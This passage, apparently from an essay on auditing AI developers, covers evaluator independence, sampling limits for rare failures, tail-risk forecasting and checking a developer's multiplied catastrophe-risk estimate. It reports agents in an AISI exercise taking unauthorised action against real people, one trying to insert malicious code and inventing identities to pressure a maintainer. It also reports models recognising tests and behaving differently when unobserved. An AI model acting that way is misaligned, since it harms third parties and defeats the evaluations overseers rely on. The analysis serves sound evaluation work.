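METR tries to protect its independence by refusing payment from AI companies. This answers the part of Scholl's argument that concerns revenue, because developers have no fee to withhold. But METR still depends on developers for access. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with developers' staff. It also works from a research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Auditors that don't charge developers also need donors, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

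Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by taking its business elsewhere. Developers could still jointly pressure the fund, particularly if contributions were voluntary and a company could threaten to leave. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, which would help, and compulsory contributions would probably help more. They also want evaluators to rotate between developers, but Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little if the client still chooses the next auditor.

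Assigning auditors is the most direct way to keep developers from shopping for leniency. Scholl notes that random assignment was part of the solution discussed for rating agencies, but he thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their tests. This seems too pessimistic, because a public body could give more assignments to the IVOs whose results held up when someone else repeated the work, much as Gujarat paid its most accurate auditors more. IVOs would then compete to be accurate instead of to please developers. The supply of evaluators is a bigger difficulty. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all making similar measurements, whereas an AI evaluator who specializes in biology can't stand in for one who specializes in hacking.

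After Enron, the United States created the PCAOB under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to inspect auditors. It also decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Its inspectors can examine last year's audit without waiting for a catastrophe, which answers Scholl's complaint that penalties come too late. If the lenient IVO in the earlier example also faced a 20% yearly chance of an inspector catching it and ending its business, the expected cost of leniency would rise from $500,000 to about $10 million a year.

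The inspector would have to be willing to close down an evaluator even though evaluators are scarce, and would need to see enough of the original evidence to judge the evaluator's work. Illinois lets developers restrict what auditors copy or take notes on, so an inspector there might also need to visit the developer. The PCAOB was still finding frequent deficiencies in audits of financial controls in 2013, so inspection does not guarantee good audits.

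None of these measures would have given SecureBio more than four days with Astra. Kokotajlo thinks getting more time will take a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

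## What a sample of tests can show about rare failures

Even an auditor whom the developer neither chose nor paid can reach the wrong conclusion, because auditors seldom have time to examine everything. They read some of the records or run some of the possible tests, and infer the rest. This works well for common problems, but rare ones take so many more tests to detect that an audit that finds no failures may not rule out a great many of them.

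### How auditors take samples

Suppose a developer makes 2,000 changes to its models and filters in a year, and its rules require a signed red-team report for each. An auditor who can't read them all can take a sample following the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on audit sampling. The standard applies to audits of financial statements, but its terms suit this case well.

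The population is all the items the auditor wants to reach a conclusion about, here the 2,000 changes. Each change is a sampling unit. A change without a valid report is a deviation, and the tolerable rate of deviation is the highest rate the auditor will accept. If the auditor sets it at 5%, up to 100 changes could lack a valid report without altering the conclusion.

Sampling risk is the risk that a sample makes a control look better or worse than it is. The Financial Reporting Council is mainly concerned with samples that make a control look better, because they are more likely to lead to an inappropriate opinion. Samples that make it look worse usually just lead to extra work. Non-sampling risk covers every other way an auditor can reach a wrong conclusion, such as failing to recognise a deviation. Larger samples reduce sampling risk but not non-sampling risk. For example, an auditor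 could read all 2,000 reports and still not notice that managers signed them after release.

The auditor must give every item a chance of being selected and obtain evidence that the list of items is complete. If a document is lost and the auditor cannot find a suitable substitute, the auditor counts the item as a deviation. An AI evaluator who followed the same rule would count a test run with missing logs as a failure.

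### A sample with no failures

Suppose the auditor picks n items at random and finds all of them in order. If the true rate of deviation is p, each item has a 1 − p chance of being in order, so the chance that all n are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor then looks for the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, the same convention that many auditors use in the audit risk model:

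(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If all 59 sampled changes have reports, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of changes without one is below 5% (the exact bound is just under 5%). This means that if the true rate were 5% or higher, a sample of 59 with no missing reports would occur at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 5%.

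If one report in a sample of 59 is missing, the auditor can conclude only that the rate of missing reports is below about 8%, rather than the original 5%. An auditor who expects to find one missing report has to plan for 93 items to support the 5% figure.

The same formula applies to tests of a model, as long as each test is a random draw from the uses the auditor cares about. The last column below assumes a model with 100 million uses a day.

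| Tests without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence | Failures a day this rate would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Below 5% | 5 million |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | Below 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But an auditor who has seen no failures in only 3,000 tests can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 50,000 times a day.

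For the most dangerous kinds of failure, even one would be too many. A model used 100 million times a day is used 36.5 billion times a year. To support a claim that it fails less than once a year on average, an auditor would need about 110 billion tests without a failure, equal to about three years of actual use, and a claim of less than one failure a century would require as many tests as 300 years of use.

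### When the grader misses failures

So far, the auditor has recognised every failure. In practice, evaluators often use another AI model to grade the answers, because nobody can read millions of them. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the sample puts a ceiling on the failures it catches, which is 0.8p. The bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (0.8 × n) = 3.75 ÷ n

After 3,000 clean tests, the supported rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or 125,000 failures a day. The auditor could get back to 0.1% by running about 750 more tests.

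That is a modest correction, but it relies on two assumptions. First, evaluators have to know that the grader catches 80% of failures. If they measured this by giving it 100 known failures, of which it caught 80, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 71%, and the bound would rise to about 0.14%. Second, the grader has to miss failures more or less at random. If it misses 20% because it never detects dangerous advice written as computer code, no number of clean grades could rule out that the model gives such advice every time someone asks for it.

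### Ten runs out of 122

When a test does find failures, its results give a range for the failure rate rather than only an upper limit. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had AI agents attempt a hacking challenge on simulated networks while they had access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

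Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, 10 or more failures would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and 10 or fewer would be equally unlikely if it were at the top.

However, the pooled rate doesn't describe any particular model well. AISI traced two of the 19 unauthorised actions to one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounts for the other nine of the ten runs. Mythos 5 ran 43 times, so its rate was 21%, with an interval of about 10% to 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in one of its 35 runs, which gives an interval from 0.1% to 15%. The other five models had no such runs in 44 attempts between them, but by the zero-failure formula this supports only an average rate below about 7%.

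Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. If this led to several of the nine bad runs, the test contained fewer than nine independent failures.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. That seems right, since an interval around 8% doesn't account for the differences between these conditions and ordinary use.

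### Tests that resemble real use

The formulas are valid only for the conditions the tests come from. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability of ordinary software can vary greatly from one user to another, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another. AI models add at least three difficulties.

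Attackers don't choose their requests at random. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguards. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million attempts when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but in 28% of attempts when given one of the rewordings.

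Someone who deliberately searches for a wording that makes a model fail needs to find it only once, and can then reuse it or post it online. Three million ordinary requests without a failure would be poor evidence of how often the model will fail after that. An auditor can still test a model against attackers, but has to include the attackers' skill and the time they had in the conclusion, because no random sample of attacks exists.

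Updates can invalidate old test results because each new version of a model is a new population. After its July incident, AISI (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this general kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempted fix may introduce a new fault and that there is no upper limit to the damage. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. A developer that updates its model every month would therefore have to rerun most of its tests every month.

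The third difficulty is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo and OpenAI found. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR in September 2026, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. METR has raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's alignment tests.

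Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 300 are evidence about how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved, so the upper limit that the tests support for its failure rate in that situation rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the auditor has no evidence about its unobserved behaviour. The auditor usually won't know how many tests the model recognised. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings in which they were obtained. But he also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models, when they game a task, aren't doing so for some long-term goal, so on his view recognising a test doesn't yet mean that a model is hiding a plan.

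### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has partly addressed these problems. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests cover too little, don't represent actual use and are easy to recognise as tests. They took conversations users had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Because these are ordinary requests from real users, they contain little to indicate a test.

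The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at any post-release data, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the results. The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. This is good evidence that tests based on real use can predict fairly common problems.

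A sample of past conversations is much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. A million conversations without a failure would support an estimated failure rate below 3 in a million, which still allows up to 300 failures a day if the system is used 100 million times a day. Old conversations also can't represent people who start using a new model for something its predecessor couldn't do, and they contain few of the attacks that people will invent later.

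OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually cannot share private conversations with outside researchers. An auditor who wants a representative sample of them may therefore have to work inside the developer. Otherwise the developer has to choose the sample, which removes much of the reason for having an auditor.

### Aircraft software and the limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied the same binomial reasoning as above to a flight computer that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A computer that exactly meets this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure, and a single failure is too little evidence for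 a precise estimate. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait to 114 years, but they thought that cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether a program's record of improvement could replace some of the testing. In one experiment, testers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Even if the program received only one input a minute and testers could run it a thousand times faster than in real use, finding the last necessary bug would take 42 years.

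Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They started with no opinion about a program's reliability and asked what to believe after it had run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without a failure is then:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without failure before they could give it even odds of running another billion.

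Such strict targets can be reasonable for widely used systems. Civil aircraft are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, at this rate, a single aircraft system would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A widely used AI model has far more chances to fail than a fleet of aircraft.

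The argument has had a lasting influence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level of safety. But the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case. He worries that they will miss chances to reduce risk if they never try, though he doubts that quantifying reliability will be practical everywhere.

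AI developers can do many more tests than aircraft engineers can, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and a conversation takes much less time than a flight. Three million tests would be expensive but possible, so developers can often support a claim of one failure in a million for failures that a grader can recognise in an ordinary conversation. The impossibility argument applies to AI mainly where readers want assurance about events that should never happen.

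### Starting from prior evidence

Auditors usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps how engineers built it, how earlier versions behaved or what other tests found. In a Bayesian calculation, they express this knowledge as a prior probability and update it with the test results, so strong prior evidence could make up for a small sample.

A simple model treats the prior as a number of imaginary tests without a failure. If the prior counts as m such tests and the auditor runs n real ones without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ (m + n). To support a bound of one in a million with 3,000 real tests, the auditor needs a prior equivalent to about 2,997,000 tests, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

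Under a different prior, a modest number of clean tests is still very weak evidence against rare failures, though it can be strong evidence against more common ones. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model never gives out usable weapons instructions and that it does so once in a million uses. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability of the one-in-a-million rate falls only from 50% to 49.9%. If the possible rate were one in a thousand, the same tests would cut its probability from 50% to about 5%.

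Littlewood and Strigini accept the Bayesian method but doubt that anyone can justify a strong enough prior. Under their simplest assumptions, a developer whose last ten models were all safe still faces a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) that the next one won't be. The calculation also assumes that someone has established that the first ten were safe and that the new model is similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software. AI developers are in a worse position because they usually release a new model to do things the old one couldn't.

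Expert confidence is another possible source of evidence about rare failures. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) assume that some uncertainty is inevitable and that expert judgment will continue to matter. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a safeguard fails less than once in a million uses but has no idea how often it fails if that is wrong. A cautious reader has to allow for the possibility that, if the expert is wrong, the safeguard fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use could then be slightly more than 1%, almost all of it due to the expert's doubt. Claiming an even lower failure rate would barely change this figure, so the expert would have to find reasons to be more than 99% sure.

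Developers can combine modest claims about several safeguards into a strong one if the safeguards fail independently. For example, a filter and a separate monitor that each miss one dangerous request in a thousand would then together miss one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, because the teams made similar mistakes and some inputs were hard for everyone. A request subtle enough to get past a filter is probably more likely than average to get past a monitor too. The same assumption matters for any risk estimate that multiplies several factors together.

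Prior evidence is still useful where engineers understand a safeguard well. A computer with no network connection can't send a model's weights over the internet, and an auditor can be confident of this after inspecting the machine and its cables. Nobody has a comparably simple reason to believe that a language model will always refuse a dangerous request.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A sample of tests can provide more information than a count of failures. Seismologists estimate the chance of a very large earthquake partly from the number of smaller ones. AI researchers can similarly estimate the chance of a rare failure if they can measure how close a model came to failing in each test.

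In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, many of whom work at Anthropic, estimated how often a query would produce a harmful answer if asked repeatedly. A query that produces a harmless answer in one test might still produce a harmful one once in a million tries. They call this chance the elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

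The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and under their power law it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict a serious weakness without having seen any harmful answers. In practice, the researchers fitted a line through the ten highest values in the sample and extended it.

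To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a standard bell-shaped distribution. Low forecasts matter most because they lead a developer to underestimate the risk. The researchers had similar success predicting whether some instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

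These results are impressive for such small samples, but an auditor should be careful with them. The average error in the main experiment was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation across at most three orders of magnitude, while a real deployment could require five or six. In most of the experiments, they predicted the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken too much computation. They also assumed that people would use the model as it was used in the tests and that attackers would not adapt.

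Later work has removed some of these limits. Instead of relying on a single sentence, Angell and colleagues directly estimated how often a model gives any harmful answer. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, then gave each harmful answer less weight the more the alteration had raised its probability. An answer 1,000 times more likely to come from the altered copy than from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

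The researchers also showed why such estimates are useful. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions, and its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they asked each question 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. An auditor who tried each question once would have missed most of the questions that can produce harmful answers. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which many outside auditors don't have. The researchers tested it only on small models with single questions, and they warn that an AI grader can be wrong and that a capable misaligned system might evade it.

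*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare events using only a model's answers. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, each more extreme than the last. For example, if one in ten answers is long, one in ten long answers is very long, and so on, four such steps lead to an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The researchers applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and sometimes needed as few as 200 tests. However, they studied excessive length and repetition, using artificially generated prompts. They state that their probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often something will happen in deployment.

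All three methods work best when a severe failure is a more extreme version of a mild one. This is true of length, and perhaps of a model's willingness to answer a forbidden question. But Littlewood and Strigini observed that software tends to fail because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and seldom because some measurable stress becomes too high. An agent that behaves well in a million tasks and then attacks a real company because of an unusual prompt may show no smaller failures first. Extrapolation can therefore give a developer valuable warning that a model is more dangerous than its tests suggest, but it is much less able to establish that a model is safe.

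### Why release records are different

For a stricter test of the developer with 2,000 changes, an auditor might lower the tolerable rate from 5% to 1%. This requires 299 clean reports, which a small team could read in a few weeks. The auditor can confirm that the list is complete, choose reports at random and tell whether a signature is missing. The reports also stay the same whether or not an auditor reads them.

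Up to 20 of the 2,000 changes could still lack a report, including the most important ones. The auditor can address this by stratifying, which means dividing the changes into groups and sampling each group separately. For example, the auditor could read the reports for all 40 major releases and sample only the minor updates. If everything is in order, the auditor has a reasonable basis for a positive opinion on compliance, much as if they had read all 2,000 reports.

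An auditor could give a similar opinion on some model outputs. For example, a shop might claim that its chatbot gave customers the wrong refund policy in fewer than 1% of last year's conversations. The conversations are logged, someone can check each answer against the policy, and a few mistakes would do little harm.

An auditor asked to certify that a model will not cause a catastrophe has almost none of these advantages. Most of the conversations in the population haven't happened yet, and some will involve attackers who adapt to the safeguards they find. A single failure could be material, so the tolerable failure rate is close to zero and the required sample is impossibly large. Stratifying the population doesn't solve this, because nobody can list in advance the conversations that deserve a full examination.

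Sampling a model's responses also can't establish the chance of a catastrophe on its own. A test can show that a model gave usable instructions for a weapon, but a catastrophe also requires a person who wants to use them, has the materials and skill, and escapes detection. More transcripts wouldn't show how likely those conditions are. Developers have to estimate those likelihoods from other evidence, and an auditor asked about the chance of a catastrophe has to examine how they did so.

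## How auditors test estimates and contingencies that a company supplies

Many figures in company accounts are estimates, such as how many of a bank's borrowers will default or how many of a carmaker's cars will come back under warranty. Auditors can't check these figures against receipts, but they can test whether the company had good reasons for them. Auditors can apply the same tests to an AI developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, though some are much less informative there than they are for warranties.

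The main rules are in the IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)* and, for American listed companies, the PCAOB's *AS 2501*. Under both, the auditor can test how the company made its estimate, make an independent estimate, compare the company's figure with what happened afterwards, or combine these procedures.

Both boards wrote their standards for financial statements, and the IAASB defines an accounting estimate as an amount of money, so neither standard would apply to an opinion on a developer's risk estimate. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 could still use the procedures, and financial auditors already use them for some figures that aren't amounts of money. The Australian version of the international standard, AUASB's *ASA 540 Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, gives the example of how long an asset will remain useful.

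### A risk estimate in four factors

Consider an invented developer whose risk report covers one danger, that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills thousands of people. The developer multiplies four figures:

50 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00001

This is 1 in 100,000 a year. (Strictly, it is the expected number of attacks in a year, but for numbers this small that is almost the same as the chance of at least one.)

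| Factor | Developer's figure | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 50 | Accounts that staff banned last year |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 0.01 | 300 red-team attacks, none successful |
| Chance that the model then gives decisive help | 0.02 | A survey of the developer's own biologists |
| Chance that the attacker then completes the attack | 0.001 | One consultant's judgment |

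Help is decisive if the attacker would have failed without it. Evidence for a published risk estimate can include a survey of employees. Anthropic, for example, has surveyed its own staff about what its models can do.

Suppose the government tolerates a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year. The developer estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000, so the model appears to pass easily.

### Testing how the developer made the estimate

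An auditor who tests the company's process looks at the method, the data and the significant assumptions. The IAASB requires the auditor to plan this work without favouring evidence that supports the company's figure.

An auditor can check the multiplication in a few seconds, but needs longer to work out whether these are the right four figures to multiply. The formula has no term for a thief who steals the model's weights and runs it without filters, or for an employee who misuses an internal version. If either is a realistic route to an attack, the estimate is too low even if all four figures are accurate. The method would also be hard to audit if the developer had asked another AI model to supply one of the figures, because there might be no way to trace how that model reached its answer.

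Next, the auditor checks the data. The PCAOB requires evidence that information from the company is accurate and complete. The auditor might trace all 50 attempts to banned accounts and find every record accurate, but the count could easily be incomplete because the records include only the attempts that staff noticed. If the monitoring catches half of all attempts, the true number is 100. The red team's clean sample of 300 supports a failure rate below 1%, but only against attackers with about the same skill and time as the red team.

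The PCAOB ordinarily treats an assumption as significant if a small change in it would change the estimate a lot, it is open to manipulation or bias, it involves data nobody can observe, or it depends on what the company intends to do. All four of the developer's figures qualify, because doubling any of them doubles the estimate.

The safeguard figure also assumes that the developer will keep its filters as strict as they were during the red-team test. To test an assumption about a company's intentions, the auditor considers whether the company has done what it said it would in the past, reviews its written plans, and assesses whether it can carry them out. A developer that loosened its filters twice last year after customers complained would have trouble defending the 0.01 figure.

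Assumptions also have to be consistent with one another and with the rest of the business. If the sales department tells investors that the number of users will triple, the safety team needs a reason to expect the same 50 attempts as last year.

The PCAOB wants auditors to evaluate assumptions in combination as well as individually. This matters a great deal when a company multiplies probabilities, because each of the developer's figures should describe only the people who got past the previous step. The consultant who supplied the 0.001 may have been thinking of attackers in general, most of whom are incompetent.

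Imagine that only 5 of the 50 attempts come from skilled attackers. The safeguards fail against them 10% of the time and never fail against the other 45, so the average is still 1%. The skilled attackers would complete an attack 1% of the time after getting decisive help, and the others never would, so that average is still 0.1%. Every average matches the developer's figure, but the risk is now:

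5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This is ten times the developer's estimate and equal to the government's limit. An auditor who checked each of the four figures separately would have found nothing wrong.

### Making an independent range

If the company hasn't dealt properly with the uncertainty in its estimate, the IAASB requires the auditor to ask the company to do more work, reconsider the figure or disclose more. If the response is inadequate, the auditor has to develop a separate estimate or range where practicable. A range may include only amounts that are supported by enough evidence and that the auditor has found reasonable, so the auditor can't widen it just to be cautious.

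Suppose the auditor consults biologists, the police and a second red team and arrives at the ranges below. The last column shows the yearly risk if one factor rises to the top of its range and the other three stay at the developer's figures.

| Factor | Developer's figure | Auditor's range | Risk with this factor at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 50 | 20 to 200 | 4 in 100,000 |
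| Safeguards fail | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Decisive help | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attack completed | 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |

Any one of the last three could alone raise the risk to the limit. If two are at their highest values, the risk is ten times the limit.

Multiplying the four lowest figures gives 6 in 10 million, and multiplying the four highest gives 4 in 100, which is about 67,000 times as high. This spread overstates the uncertainty because all four factors are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges.

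The auditor can do better by treating each range as having a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (in which an estimate is as likely to be too high by a factor of two as too low by the same factor), the 90% range for the product runs from about 9 in a million to 2.6 in 1,000. The middle value is about 1.5 in 10,000, and the risk has about a 60% chance of being above the government's limit.

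A reader who needs a single probability for next year should use the average, which is about 7 in 10,000, or roughly 70 times the developer's estimate. The average is higher than the middle value because the worst cases pull it up.

The errors may not be independent. If the model is more capable than the auditor thinks, it will probably both give decisive help more often and get more attackers through the later steps, so the auditor's estimates of both factors would be too low. If all four errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be as wide as the one from multiplying the extremes. The right range is probably somewhere between that one and the one that assumes independence, but the auditor has little evidence for choosing a point between them. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows how much the result depends on that choice.

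It also reveals a pattern in the developer's figures. All four are within the auditor's ranges, but each is nearer to the low end (when measured in multiples) and one is at the very bottom. The IAASB requires auditors to look for such patterns, because judgments that are individually reasonable can together be a sign of bias. The developer may not have intended to mislead anyone. People who believe their model is safe will tend to pick the lower of two defensible figures, and four such choices can make the result far too low.

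With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the auditor can't tell whether the risk is tolerable, but can say that the evidence doesn't support the developer's claim to be ten times below the limit. A very uncertain estimate can still be good enough for a decision if the limit is outside the range. If the government tolerated a risk of 1 in 20, even the worst combination would pass, and if it tolerated only 1 in 10 million, even the best would fail.

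To show that the worst combination was below 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to reduce it by a factor of 400. If the developer relied on the safeguards alone, it would need to show that they fail less than once in 4,000 attempts, which would take about 12,000 expert attacks without a success. Improving the evidence on several factors at once would probably be cheaper.

### Later events and earlier estimates

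Financial auditors can often check a company's estimate against events that happen before they sign the report. A company might estimate in December that a lawsuit will cost it $8 million, then settle in February for $12 million. The settlement is strong evidence about the December estimate, unless something important changed in between. The PCAOB warns that such changes become more likely as time passes.

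A year without a catastrophe does almost nothing to help auditors distinguish the developer's estimate from one 4,000 times higher. If the true risk of an attack were 4 in 100 a year, the worst combination in the auditor's range, there would still be a 96% chance of no attack in a year and about a two in three chance of none in ten years.

The auditor can learn more by comparing the individual factors with later events. If staff find 60 serious attempts in the first six months, the estimate of 50 a year is too low. Or a hobbyist might publish a prompt in March that gets past the filters half the time. If the same prompt would have worked in December, the weakness was already there when the developer wrote its report, and the estimate of 0.01 was wrong. If the prompt works only because of a February update, it is evidence about the new version, and the auditor can learn little from it about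 the old estimate.

The IAASB also requires the auditor to look at how the company's previous estimates turned out. This helps the auditor see where this year's estimates are likely to go wrong, and isn't meant to criticise past judgments that were reasonable given what people knew at the time. Suppose the developer predicted 10, 20 and 30 serious attempts in the last three years, and staff later found 25, 50 and 75. The developer may have had a good excuse each time, but the actual number was 2.5 times the prediction in all three years. If the developer predicts 50 attempts this year, the auditor has a strong reason to expect about 125.

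Such a review needs predictions that the developer wrote down before it knew the outcome. OpenAI's forecasts of how GPT-5.4 would misbehave are a good example for fairly common problems, but nobody can build the same record for catastrophes. The AUASB accepts that some accounting estimates also have no outcome that would help an auditor, such as an estimate of what buyers would have paid for an asset on a particular day. Buyers may have changed their minds by the time the company sells it.

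### Specialists and management's own word

The IAASB requires the auditor to decide whether the team needs specialised skills to plan the work and evaluate the evidence. Few accountants can judge whether a model's advice would get a novice past a difficult step in making a virus, so the auditor would need a biologist for this, preferably one who had not worked for the developer.

The auditor also has to consider how competent and objective the developer's own experts are. The AUASB notes that an expert's assumptions become the company's own once the company uses them in an estimate. So if a consultant chose the 0.001, the developer needs to know the consultant's reasons and be able to explain them, however respected the consultant is.

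Auditors who hire a specialist may still discount what the specialist tells them. In experiments described in Griffith's *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates* (2014), auditors who saw their client as more credible gave less weight to the caveats that specialists attached to their results, and judged a biased estimate to be more reasonable. This seems a real danger in AI safety, where an auditor could easily be impressed by a developer's scientists and treat a biologist's "I really can't tell" as routine caution.

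The auditor also asks management for written representations, which under the IAASB's rules cover whether the methods, significant assumptions and data are appropriate for the purpose. These are useful for putting on record things that only management knows. A signed statement that the developer has handed over every attempt it detected makes it harder to hide some of them later, and a statement that it intends to keep its filters in place is at least a commitment that others can quote. But auditors can't treat representations as sufficient evidence on their own, because a chief executive's signed statement that 0.001 is appropriate, for example, adds no information about biological attacks.

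### Losses that may never happen

A contingent loss, which depends on an uncertain future event, is the closest thing in ordinary accounts to a possible catastrophe. The usual example is a lawsuit that the company may lose. American companies follow ASC 450, and most others follow IAS 37, the international equivalent. Both standards sort possible losses by likelihood.

| Likelihood | ASC 450 | IAS 37 |
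|---|---|---|
| Probable | The loss is likely. The company records it if it can reasonably estimate the amount | A payment is more likely than not. The company records its best estimate |
| In between | The chance is more than remote but less than likely. The company describes the loss and gives an estimate or range, or says that it can't | The company describes the possible loss and, where practicable, estimates its effect |
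| Remote | The chance is slight. The company usually need not mention it | The company need not mention it |

The American standard, ASC 450, attaches no percentages to "probable", "reasonably possible" or "remote", and the international standard, IAS 37, gives none for "remote". ASC 450 defines "probable" as "likely", which accountants generally understand to mean something stronger than "more likely than not", the test in IAS 37. The same lawsuit can therefore be a recorded loss under IAS 37 and only a footnote under ASC 450.

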